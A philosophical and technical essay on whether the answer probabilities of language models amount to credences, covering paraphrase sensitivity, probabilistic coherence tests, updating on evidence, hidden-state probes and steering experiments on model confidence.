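Keeling and Street object that any rule for deriving a credence from a model's probabilities arbitrarily favours one wording, such as "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", over others that mean the same. This objection is harder to answer than their one about temperature, because training gives a reason to prefer one temperature but no reason to prefer one phrasing. Even if one phrasing is the most common in the training text, that doesn't justify preferring it, because a person's confidence isn't tied to the most common way of asking.

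Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, measured how much the wording matters. They took 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 Google searches and paraphrased each one. For example, "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" became "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They then divided a fixed number of sampled answers among the wordings, such as twelve to one wording or two to each of six.

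This design splits the variation in the answers into a part within wordings and a part between them. If pᵢ is the cluster probability of one answer under wording i, and p̄ is the average over equally weighted wordings, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

Suppose a model gives Fincher a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under another. The average is 0.7 and the total variance is 0.21, of which 0.17 is within the wordings and 0.04 is between them. If the probability were 0.7 under both, all 0.21 would be within the wordings. Cox and colleagues make the same split using the answers' embeddings instead of clusters.

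They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC of the total variance. (They call this calibration, but it measures discrimination.)

| Twelve answers drawn from | Base, trivia | Chat, trivia | Base, searches | Chat, searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| 2 wordings | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.783 | 0.711 |
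| 3 wordings | 0.881 | 0.828 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| 4 wordings | 0.881 | 0.825 | 0.779 | 0.729 |
| 6 wordings | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

Using more wordings clearly helped the chat model but hardly helped the base model. One explanation is that the chat model nearly always gives its best guess. If it is uncertain between two directors, it may always name one under one wording and the other under the next, so its uncertainty shows only when the wording changes. A small change in the prompt could then move a cluster probability from near 1 to near 0 while the model's underlying state hardly changed.

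Cox and colleagues also report that the share of variance between wordings was higher for the chat model. With two wordings, it was 38.0% against 34.0% on trivia and 32.1% against 25.5% on searches. They estimate that a model unaffected by wording would still have a share of about 17% from sampling noise. The comparison between models is less convincing than the AUROC, because a small constant in their formula sets the share to 50% for any question where the answers don't vary, so a chat model that repeats itself would score as more sensitive to wording. With six wordings, where the share from noise alone is also 50%, the two models differed by only about one percentage point.

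Other studies also find that wording matters, and in some of them base models again do better. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice options under different paraphrases. The average correlation was above 0.7 for a 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen and below 0.2 for every other model.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) put open-ended survey questions, such as what the most important problem is, to four tuned models. Changing only the spacing and punctuation left the entropy of the answers almost the same. Drawing the answers from ten paraphrases instead of one fixed prompt raised the entropy by 0.98 on average. These questions have no single right answer, so the spread doesn't measure doubt. But the result shows that the answers to one wording can be only a small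 part of what a model might say.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* tested the cluster probabilities themselves. A Qwen reasoning model answered 1,500 factual questions in two wordings each, with 16 samples per wording, and the probability of its leading answer differed by 0.163 on average. Chance explains much of this difference, since two sets of 16 samples would differ by about 0.13 on average even if the true probability were 0.7 under both wordings. The test can also miss instability, because it compares only the sizes of the leading clusters, not their contents. A model that gave the answer "Fincher" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and "Coppola" 0.9 under the other would appear perfectly stable.

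### Whether an average over wordings is a credence

A natural remedy is to average. For m wordings of one question, Cox and colleagues define the model's distribution over the underlying meaning as

Q = (1/m) Σ Qᵢ, over all wordings i

where Qᵢ is the distribution of answers under wording i. They call Q the model's true distribution and prove that sampling wordings at random converges on it. The proof assumes that all wordings count equally, and it shows only that the sampling method finds the average. Whether the average is what the model believes is a separate matter. Keeling and Street anticipate the proposal in a footnote, where they say that it would need its own theoretical justification.

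Averaging over wordings is useful. For GPT-3.5 on trivia, semantic entropy computed from one answer to each of six wordings did as well as semantic entropy computed from twelve answers to one wording, with AUROCs of 0.803 and 0.801. But the average depends on which paraphrases the researcher chooses, so it is better described as a new construct than as a credence the model already had. Suppose Fincher gets 0.9 under formal wordings and 0.3 under casual ones. The average is 0.7 with four formal and two casual wordings, but 0.5 with two formal and four casual ones.

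The average also hides differences that matter for belief. A model that gives Fincher 0.5 under every wording has the same average as a model that gives him 1 under half of them and 0 under the rest, but the second model shows no doubt in any single conversation. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) accepts this and describes a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, rather than one coherent view. On that description, the average is the chance of getting a view that favours Fincher.

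A defender can say that averaging over wordings removes measurement error, as averaging repeated readings from a shaky thermometer does. That would be right if the probabilities under different wordings scattered around one underlying value. The average over one set of paraphrases should then match the average over a new set and predict the model's bets better than any single wording does. Dixon's corrected estimates mostly changed little under paraphrasing but were less stable when the order of the prompt changed, so the new set would have to vary the order as well as the wording.

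### What logic requires across prompts

Coherence is a stronger requirement than stability because it also constrains probabilities across questions with different meanings. The cluster probabilities for one prompt add up to 1 by construction, so testing coherence requires several prompts. The table gives the main constraints for a tennis final between players A and B.

| Constraint | Formula | Example |
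|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(X) + p(not X) = 1 | "A won" and "A did not win" |
| Entailment | p(X) ≤ p(Y), if X implies Y | "A won in straight sets" and "A won" |
| Conjunction | p(X and Y) = p(X) × p(Y given X) | "A won the first set and the match" |
| Total probability | p(Y) = p(X) p(Y given X) + p(not X) p(Y given not X) | "A won", split by who won the first set |

The last two constraints need conditional probabilities, which a researcher can get by adding a supposition to the prompt, such as "Suppose A won the first set." The conjunction rule must also give the same result in either order, so that p(X) p(Y given X) equals p(Y) p(X given Y). *CONTESTS* (2024) gives an invented case in which multiplying the probabilities for a two-word sentence gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in one order and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in the other. A chatbot's program always multiplies string probabilities from left to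 right, which prevents this mismatch, but only among probabilities that follow a single prompt.

Suppose a model answers "Who won?" with A 60% of the time and B 40%, and answers "Who lost?" with A 70% of the time and B 30%. Each pair of probabilities adds up to 1, but someone who held them as credences would pay $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if A won, and $0.70 for a bet that returns $1 if A lost. Together the bets cost $1.30 and return $1 whoever won, so this person would be certain to lose $0.30. A writing habit could easily produce these probabilities, such as tending to name the more famous player whichever question is asked.

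Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn such losses into a measure of incoherence, building on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. It is the largest profit that someone betting against the model could guarantee:

profit = max over bets b of the min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(oᵢ − pᵢ), where Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for proposition i, oᵢ is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, and bᵢ is the stake, which is negative for a bet against the proposition. In the tennis example, the opponent sells the model half a unit of each bet and gains 0.15 whoever won. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this profit equals the size of the smallest adjustment that makes the probabilities coherent, measured by the largest change to any one of them. In the example, it is enough to lower each probability by 0.15, from 0.6 to 0.45 and from 0.7 to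 0.55.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) repairs a proposition and its negation by averaging their log-odds:

logit(p) = ½ [logit p(A won) − logit p(A lost)]

The result for the tennis final is also about 0.45. Either repair makes B the favourite, although A led when the model answered "Who won?" A defender who says the model believed A had won would have to explain why "Who won?" counts for more than the other prompt.

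### Tests on the probabilities of answers

Few researchers have tested coherence on cluster probabilities. Most have asked models to state a probability, which is a different number.

Li, He and Li (2026) come close to a direct test in *Beyond Calibration*. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. In most items, the labels were that one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The rest concerned medical research questions. They asked Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off, whether a given label applied and, in a separate prompt, whether it did not apply. For each prompt, they totalled the probability of "yes" as the first token in any capitalisation, did the same for "no", and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. This is nearly the assent and dissent formula from *Are language models rational?*, but it counts only two words,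 which together usually had about 97% of the probability. They also had the model state its probabilities as numbers, and they tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text.

| | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of p(X) + p(not X) from 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 | 0.064 |
| Pairs with "no" to both questions, out of 480 | 196 | 10 | 1 |
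| Pairs with "yes" to both questions, out of 480 | 4 | 47 | 31 |

On Andrews and Sarkar's measure, an average miss of 0.293 corresponds to a guaranteed profit of about 0.15, as large as in the tennis example. Sampling error can't explain the miss, because the first-token probabilities were read directly from the network, and repeated runs differed by only 0.005 on average. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities of "yes" added up to 0.71 on average instead of 1.

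The simplest explanation is that the model leans towards "no", which would be a habit of answering rather than a belief about the labels. No single correction would remove this lean, because the average miss was 0.477 for one label and 0.105 for another, and it was nearly as large on confident answers as on doubtful ones. Wording also contributes, since "not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event here but their probabilities differed by 0.106 on average. Qwen's stated probabilities leaned slightly towards "yes" instead, so the same model would have two incoherent sets of credences, depending on how the researcher measured them.

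That test covers one tuned model and questions about supplied texts. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* used open answers and estimated cluster probabilities from 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5. It asked two-step questions such as "In which city was the director of *Fight Club* born?" The researchers compared the probability of the leading answer with the probability the model gave when the question supplied the first step, as in "In which city was David Fincher born?" The second version should be easier, but the model was more confident on the two-step version for 31% of items. In a related test of the conjunction rule, the probability for the full question differed from the product of the probabilities for the two steps by 0.257 on average.

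The paper concludes that current confidence estimates can't be coherent probabilities, but its figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. Suppose a model is asked where a film's director was born. The director is David Fincher, but the model gives him a probability of only 0.1 and gives Sofia Coppola 0.9. If it is sure that Coppola was born in New York, it should answer "New York" with a probability of about 0.9. If it doesn't know much about Fincher, it might give its leading answer about his birthplace only 0.4. The test counts this as a violation of entailment, and the conjunction rule appears to fail by 0.86, since 0.1 × 0.4 is only 0.04. Yet the model is coherent. The test assumes that the model's answer to the full question relies on the right director, which may not be true when the model is wrong about who directed the film.

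Chance matters here as well. If the true probability were 0.8 for both questions, 16 samples of each would put the harder question ahead about 41% of the time. A better test would take many more samples and use the law of total probability, adding up the contributions of every director the model might name. The paper notes that a failure could mean either that the model's credences are incoherent or that its answer frequencies don't match its credences. This distinction makes no difference to the claim that the cluster probability is the credence.

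### Tests on stated probabilities

Models' stated probabilities have been incoherent since researchers began checking them systematically. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models often broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as people do. Newer models do better on simple rules. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five of them on 50 English items where a conjunction should be no more probable than one of its parts, and the models broke the rule on 0% to 10% of the items.

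Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. Each model gave 14 probabilities per stock and day, each in a separate conversation. The average profit guaranteed by betting against a model's forecasts ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so making Mistral's forecasts coherent would typically mean changing at least one by about 20 percentage points. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

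Adding an irrelevant note to the prompt, such as a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Asking for all 14 probabilities at once nearly eliminated the incoherence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a model that sees all the options together can make its numbers add up by simple arithmetic, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had coherent credences all along.

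Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, avoided this by asking every question in a separate conversation. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives their track records. The correct probability that one of them, a newspaper, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with a probability of 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability must therefore be

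0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked seven recent models for each of these numbers and compared the direct answer with the one implied by the parts. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the gap was 0.37 in log-odds, or about 9 percentage points for probabilities near one half. When the prompt supplied every figure, all the models were close to perfect on the simpler items, but some did worse on claims with several linked parts. The average gap in log-odds on those claims was 0.38 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Every model did worse on them when the prompt used words such as "usually" instead of figures.

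Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate errors that change with the wording from errors that persist. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly scattered around coherent values as the wording changed, while much of Gemini's incoherence stayed the same under all three wordings. Averaging across wordings would therefore help GLM but not Gemini. The persistent errors also varied from item to item, so no fixed correction could remove them. Separating the two kinds of error would be useful for cluster probabilities too, which also have sampling error.

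These results are good evidence that the best models can reason coherently about uncertainty. They are weak evidence about cluster probabilities, because a model that works out a probability from track records may be doing a calculation, while its answer frequencies on a trivia question don't come from such a calculation. Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs.

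### Whether confidence moves with the evidence

A credence should also respond to new information. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, *From Evidence to Belief* tests three conditions:

- p(H|E) > p(H) if E supports H
- p(H|E) < p(H) if E counts against H
- p(H|E) = p(H) if E is irrelevant to H

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different passages attached, and measured each model's confidence from the number it stated, its token probabilities and its sampled answers. The table shows the models' stated confidence on science questions.

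| Passage | GPT-3.5: confidence | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.670 | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| Supports the right answer | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| Conflicts with the right answer | 0.827 | 0.572 | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| Concerns another question | 0.714 | 0.530 | 0.861 | 0.700 |

Supporting passages raised confidence on all three measures. Conflicting passages mostly had no significant effect, and irrelevant ones lowered confidence when they should have left it unchanged, so the models failed the second and third conditions.

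However, these averages measure the model's confidence in whatever it answered, not in one fixed hypothesis, and the passage can change the answer. In the paper's illustration, the question is which organelles turn food into energy. Without a misleading passage, the model answers mitochondria with a confidence of 0.9. With a conflicting passage, it answers chloroplasts with a confidence of 0.8. The reported confidence has hardly changed, but if the two answers exclude each other, a coherent model's credence in mitochondria must have fallen from 0.9 to 0.2 or less, a large change in the direction of the evidence. With the irrelevant passage, about a flat tyre, the model answers "tire" with a confidence of 0.1, which also doesn't directly measure its credence in mitochondria.

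Cluster probabilities would allow a cleaner test, because a researcher could track the mitochondria cluster before and after each passage. The models are also old. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally break Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, when they answer without reasoning. Modern reasoning models computed the exact result when a formula for it exists, and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. As in the textile plant example, this shows that they can do the right calculation when the task requires it.

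### How much incoherence a believer can have

Requiring perfect coherence for credences would be too strict, since people are incoherent too and we still attribute credences to them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in language models, but argues that coherence can come in degrees and that departures from it are worth studying in their own right.

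The comparison with people doesn't excuse every failure, though. Li and colleagues describe support theory, a psychological account in which people's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to about 1, while their probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities add up to more than 1. Jev showed the second pattern, but Qwen's first-token probabilities showed neither. They added up to well under 1 for a statement and its negation, and to less than 1 for three possibilities.

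Zhu and Griffiths explain models' incoherent statements by analogy with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory on which people judge probabilities from a few mental samples. On such a theory, a mind could have coherent beliefs and still report them incoherently, because a few samples give only a rough estimate. Sampling could explain incoherence in a model's stated probabilities in the same way, but not in probabilities taken directly from the network, as Qwen's were, because no sampling is involved.

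A model's incoherence is reasonably small if rewording a proposition changes its probability much less than switching to another proposition does. If a model gives a proposition 0.68 under one wording and 0.72 under another, and gives most other propositions very different probabilities, then "about 0.7" is a fair description of its confidence. If rewording changes the probability as much as switching propositions does, the number reflects the prompt more than the proposition. Correlations below 0.2 between paraphrases, as in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, fail this test, while the Qwen base model's correlation of 0.7 is much closer to what a credence requires.

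People can also correct themselves. Someone who notices they are 60% sure that A won and 70% sure that A lost will change at least one number, and the change will last. GPT-OSS-120B gave coherent forecasts when it was given all the questions together, but this didn't change its weights, so users who later ask the questions separately get the same incoherent forecasts as before.

The comparison with people therefore helps defenders who say that a cluster probability *measures* a model's credence more than those who say that it *is* the credence. When a person says 60% today and 65% tomorrow, we can treat both as imperfect reports of one credence because we don't identify the credence with the report. Defenders who treat the cluster probability as a measurement can say the same about rewordings and related questions, as long as the errors are small or follow a known pattern. Those who identify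 it with the credence can't, so if Fincher gets 0.9 under one wording and 0.4 under another, they must accept that the model has two credences in the same proposition, one for each wording.

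## Whether the model represents its uncertainty before it answers

If credences are mental states, a cluster probability can at best measure a credence. A person's confidence that Canberra is the capital of Australia exists before anyone asks and affects their answer. A language model's credence would likewise have to be a state inside the network that exists before the answer and helps produce it.

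In a trivial sense, a model always represents its uncertainty before it answers, because the weights and the prompt together fix the probability of every possible answer. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the cluster probabilities before the model wrote a word. The important question is whether the network has already computed something like its uncertainty in a form that its later steps could easily use. Researchers look for this with probes, small classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers, often several thousand long, that one layer computes for one token.

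### Reading semantic entropy from a hidden state

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden states. They had the model answer each question once, choosing the most probable token at every step, and stored the hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed the semantic entropy of those ten.

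The next step turned the entropies into two labels, high and low. The cut-off is the value that makes the two groups as uniform as possible, which means that it minimises

Σ (H − mean of low group)² + Σ (H − mean of high group)²

where the first sum covers the questions below the cut-off and the second covers those above it. If six questions had entropies of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.1, the cut-off would fall between 0.3 and 1.6. Finally, Kossen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on up to 2,000 examples. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the entropy is high. For a new question, the probe needs only one hidden state and no sampling.

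The probes read the hidden state either at the last token of the question, before the model answers, or at the last token of the answer. The models were Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini for brief answers, and Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B for full sentences. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the biomedical set BioASQ.

For brief answers, probes at the end of the answer distinguished high entropy from low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, which was generally higher in later layers. The AUROC was only slightly lower at the end of the question. Some of the highest scores are misleading because BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions. Their answers have few possible meanings and therefore low entropy, so a probe can score well just by recognising the type of question.

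The early result for brief answers is also partly inevitable. The last layer's hidden state at the end of the question directly determines the probabilities of the answer's first token. If the model might write either "Paris" or "London", those probabilities are spread out, and a probe can detect the spread even if the model has no separate representation of uncertainty. Full sentences are a better test, because many start with an uninformative word such as "The". The probes also worked on full sentences, at both positions, and their scores peaked more often in the middle layers. This is the study's best evidence that the network represents uncertainty about meaning before it answers. It also fits the theory of calibration in base models, which requires the network to be able to predict how its own answers will be spread.

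Kossen and colleagues also tested whether the probe's estimates would change with the model's uncertainty. They added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which reduced Llama 2 7B's average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe was trained only on questions without passages, but its estimates of the chance of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell. In this test the probe was applied at the end of the answer rather than the end of the question.

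### Familiar and new kinds of question

The usual alternative is a probe trained on whether answers are correct. When Kossen and colleagues used both kinds of probe to detect wrong answers on familiar question sets, their average AUROCs differed by less than 0.03 for every model. On new question sets, the entropy probes did better by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the model, but worse than sampling ten answers. In all these comparisons, the probes read the network's state at the end of the answer, so the results don't show what it represents beforehand.

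Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy transfers better because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world. They also suggest that correctness probes learn quirks of one question set, such as which subjects the model is bad at.

Entropy measures uncertainty across all the answers to a question, whereas a credence is in one particular answer, so even a perfect entropy probe would not find a credence. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) gets closer by predicting the probability of a particular meaning. It projected hidden states onto two dimensions and found that states with similar probabilities lay in the same regions. It then trained a predictor to estimate this probability without sampling.

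In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model would answer correctly from its hidden state at the end of the question alone. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model answered correctly, subtracted the average for those it got wrong, and scored new questions by how far their hidden states lay in the resulting direction. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a separate model's representations of the question text. The table gives the AUROC for predicting a correct answer. Both methods learned from trivia questions, and the questions about cities asked which country a city is in.

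| Model | Trivia: probe | Trivia: text only | Cities: probe | Cities: text only | School maths: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.732 | 0.663 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.842 | 0.708 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.735 | 0.790 | 0.879 | 0.663 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.880 | 0.710 | 0.579 |
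| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.578 |

On trivia, the text alone predicted success better than the hidden state did for five of the six models. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) raises this problem for probes in general. A probe may predict success by recognising the subject or format of a question, which indicates how hard the question is likely to be, without detecting the model's awareness of its own knowledge. The cities results are harder to explain this way, because the probe predicted success better than the text did for every model.

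Probes trained on trivia failed on school mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on mathematics and got better results. For gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, a linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted whether the majority of five answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.78. At high effort, the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76, so some of the information remained but was harder for a linear probe to read.

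The same study also had difficulty ratings for competition problems, based on school students' results. Probes predicted these ratings from the hidden states better than they predicted the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 against 0.40 to 0.64. Noise explains part of the gap for gpt-oss, whose success rates came from only five attempts per problem. The gap was still large for the two Qwen models, which made 50 attempts per problem. Much of the information a probe can read before the model answers is therefore about how hard people find the question.

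*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) disputes that hidden states show whether an answer is true, finding that they mainly show whether the model is relying on stored knowledge. Probes therefore struggle to detect errors that come from the same recall process as correct answers, and such errors are more common on popular topics. Like the consistent errors that semantic entropy misses, these errors count against the probes as detectors but not against the credence reading.

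### What a successful probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from the network, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the child doesn't learn their age from their bones. The information may also be about the text the model is about to write rather than the proposition the text expresses.

The second worry is especially serious for entropy probes, because their labels summarize the model's own outputs, so the training rewards forecasting those outputs. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) shows that linear probes on the hidden states of the prompt can predict what the model will go on to do. The probes' predictions were close to random in the first quarter of the question and improved most at its final tokens. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) lists other quantities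 that a hidden state might carry, such as how uncertain the model is about its next token and how uncertain it will be one token later, both of which are about text.

For most trivia questions, doubt about the fact and spread of the answers go together. They can come apart:

| Prompt | Spread of the answers | Doubt about the fact |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of France?" | low | low |
| A question the model can't answer | high | high |
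| The same question, with an instruction to reply "Springfield" whatever the truth | low | high |
| "Name a planet" | high | low |

The training question sets consist mostly of the first two cases, so a probe that tracks spread would score almost the same as one that tracks doubt. Adding a helpful passage reduces both spread and doubt, so it doesn't distinguish the probes either. A probe that gave a high reading for the "Springfield" prompt and a low one for the planets would be tracking doubt.

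*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence from a looped model, which passes each token through the same layers several times. One probe was trained to predict which option the model would choose. On 155 wrong answers, the probe predicted the correct option 69.7% of the time and the option the model gave only 17.4% of the time. When two answers to the same question ended in different options, the probe's prediction matched each answer's option 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

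The probe was evidently not predicting the particular answer that followed, but it could still have been predicting the model's usual answer, which is its most probable cluster. A model that usually chooses the correct option and occasionally chooses a wrong one would produce the same result.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. They argue that no single standard is enough, because other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, can coincide with truth on any practical set of test sentences.

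Accuracy requires the values read from the state to be mostly right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. If the values are degrees of belief, they must score well on a strictly proper scoring rule. The correctness probes partly meet this standard, since they rank questions well on several factual subjects. But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose not to convert their scores into probabilities, so we can't tell from the results whether a reading of 0.7 would be right 70% of the time.

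Coherence requires the state to obey the probability axioms, to stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and to work for logical combinations of sentences. Semantic entropy can't meet this standard because it doesn't give each proposition its own number. Probes that read whether a statement is true can be tested for coherence, and earlier work by Herrmann and Levinstein found that one of them failed. Its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* reports more encouraging results. The probabilities it measured were seldom exactly coherent, but they generally needed only modest adjustments to become so.

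Uniformity requires one method of reading the model's state to work across subjects. The direction learned from trivia also worked on cities and birth years, but it worked less well on Olympic medals and failed on school mathematics. Directions learned from the narrower question sets were mostly unrelated. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, since a model could really track truth in different ways for different subjects, but researchers would find that hard to use.

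Use requires the model to rely on the state when it determines its output, as one relies on a belief. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a hint of this when questions to which a model replied "I don't know" lay further towards the "incorrect" end of their direction than questions it answered wrongly. The training had counted those replies as incorrect, which may explain some of the pattern, and in any case a correlation can't show that the model uses the state.

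*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether a model uses its beliefs by looking only at its behavior, comparing the beliefs it reports with its decisions. It objects that probes often need labels from researchers, which may add information that the model lacks. Entropy probes largely avoid this problem because their labels come from the model's own answers. But showing directly that an internal state affects what the model does requires changing that state.

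### Changing the state

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports the most relevant intervention. Gemma 3 27B answered factual questions that offered four answers and a fifth option to abstain. The researchers averaged its hidden states over 25 questions where the best answer was well ahead of abstaining, and separately over 25 where it was not. They then steered the model on 500 other questions by adding the difference between the two averages to the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, or subtracting it from them.

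Without steering, the model abstained 28.2% of the time. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving between the abstention option and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model acted on a given level of confidence.

The experiment shows that the direction affects behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence. The researchers defined the direction by the gap between answering and abstaining, so it could represent a preference for answering instead. The statistical analysis doesn't rule this out. The model chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining became more probable than the best answer. A change in the gap would therefore account for most of the change in behaviour, whatever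 caused the gap to change.

An observation made without steering better supports the credence reading. The researchers measured GPT-4o's probability for its chosen option when it could not abstain, then asked the same questions with abstention allowed. When this probability was 0.1 higher, the model was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain, an effect roughly ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or topic. Each option is a single token, so its probability is a simple case of a cluster probability. This probability predicted a different decision by the same model, as a credence should. However, it left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, and the confidence the model stated in words predicted abstention independently. The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, so it is hard to treat either as the model's credence.

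Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced where a model's stated confidence comes from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. It forms just after the answer. Copying the hidden state from the line break after a low-confidence answer to the line break after a high-confidence one made the model report less confidence, although the question and answer had not changed. The same kinds of intervention at the last token before the answer had no effect on the reported confidence. However, a probe at that token could predict about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break.

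Researchers can decode this information from the model's state before it answers, but the model doesn't use it to report its confidence. That state determines what the model writes, while the reported confidence depends on an assessment of the finished answer. People also reconsider answers after giving them, but they normally start from the confidence they had before. These experiments found no sign that the model does the same.

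### What a decisive experiment would show

A decisive experiment would change the model's uncertainty about one proposition in an open question and then test whether its responses to other prompts that depend on that proposition also change. Suppose a researcher steers the hidden state at the end of "Who directed *Fight Club*?" until the cluster probability of Fincher falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Steering "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" in the same direction should lower the probability of "yes" by a similar amount. The most the model would pay for a bet that returns $100 if Fincher directed the film should fall from about $90 to about $50. When asked where the film's director was born, the model should name Fincher's birthplace less often.

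The experiment would also need controls. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) has a suitable design for a related quantity. It steers the model along a direction for ambiguity, sets the strength as a percentage of the hidden state's typical size, and compares the effect on ambiguous sentences with that on clear versions of them. For *Fight Club*, the same steering should barely affect questions about other films, and steering equally strongly in a random direction should have little effect on any of the questions.

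If the answers, bets and inferences all changed together, the state would function as a credence and the cluster probability would be a fair measure of it. If only the answers changed, the state would just be part of how the model produces text, as the sceptic holds. If the bets and inferences changed but the model still named Fincher nine times in ten, the model would have a credence, but its cluster probability would not measure it.
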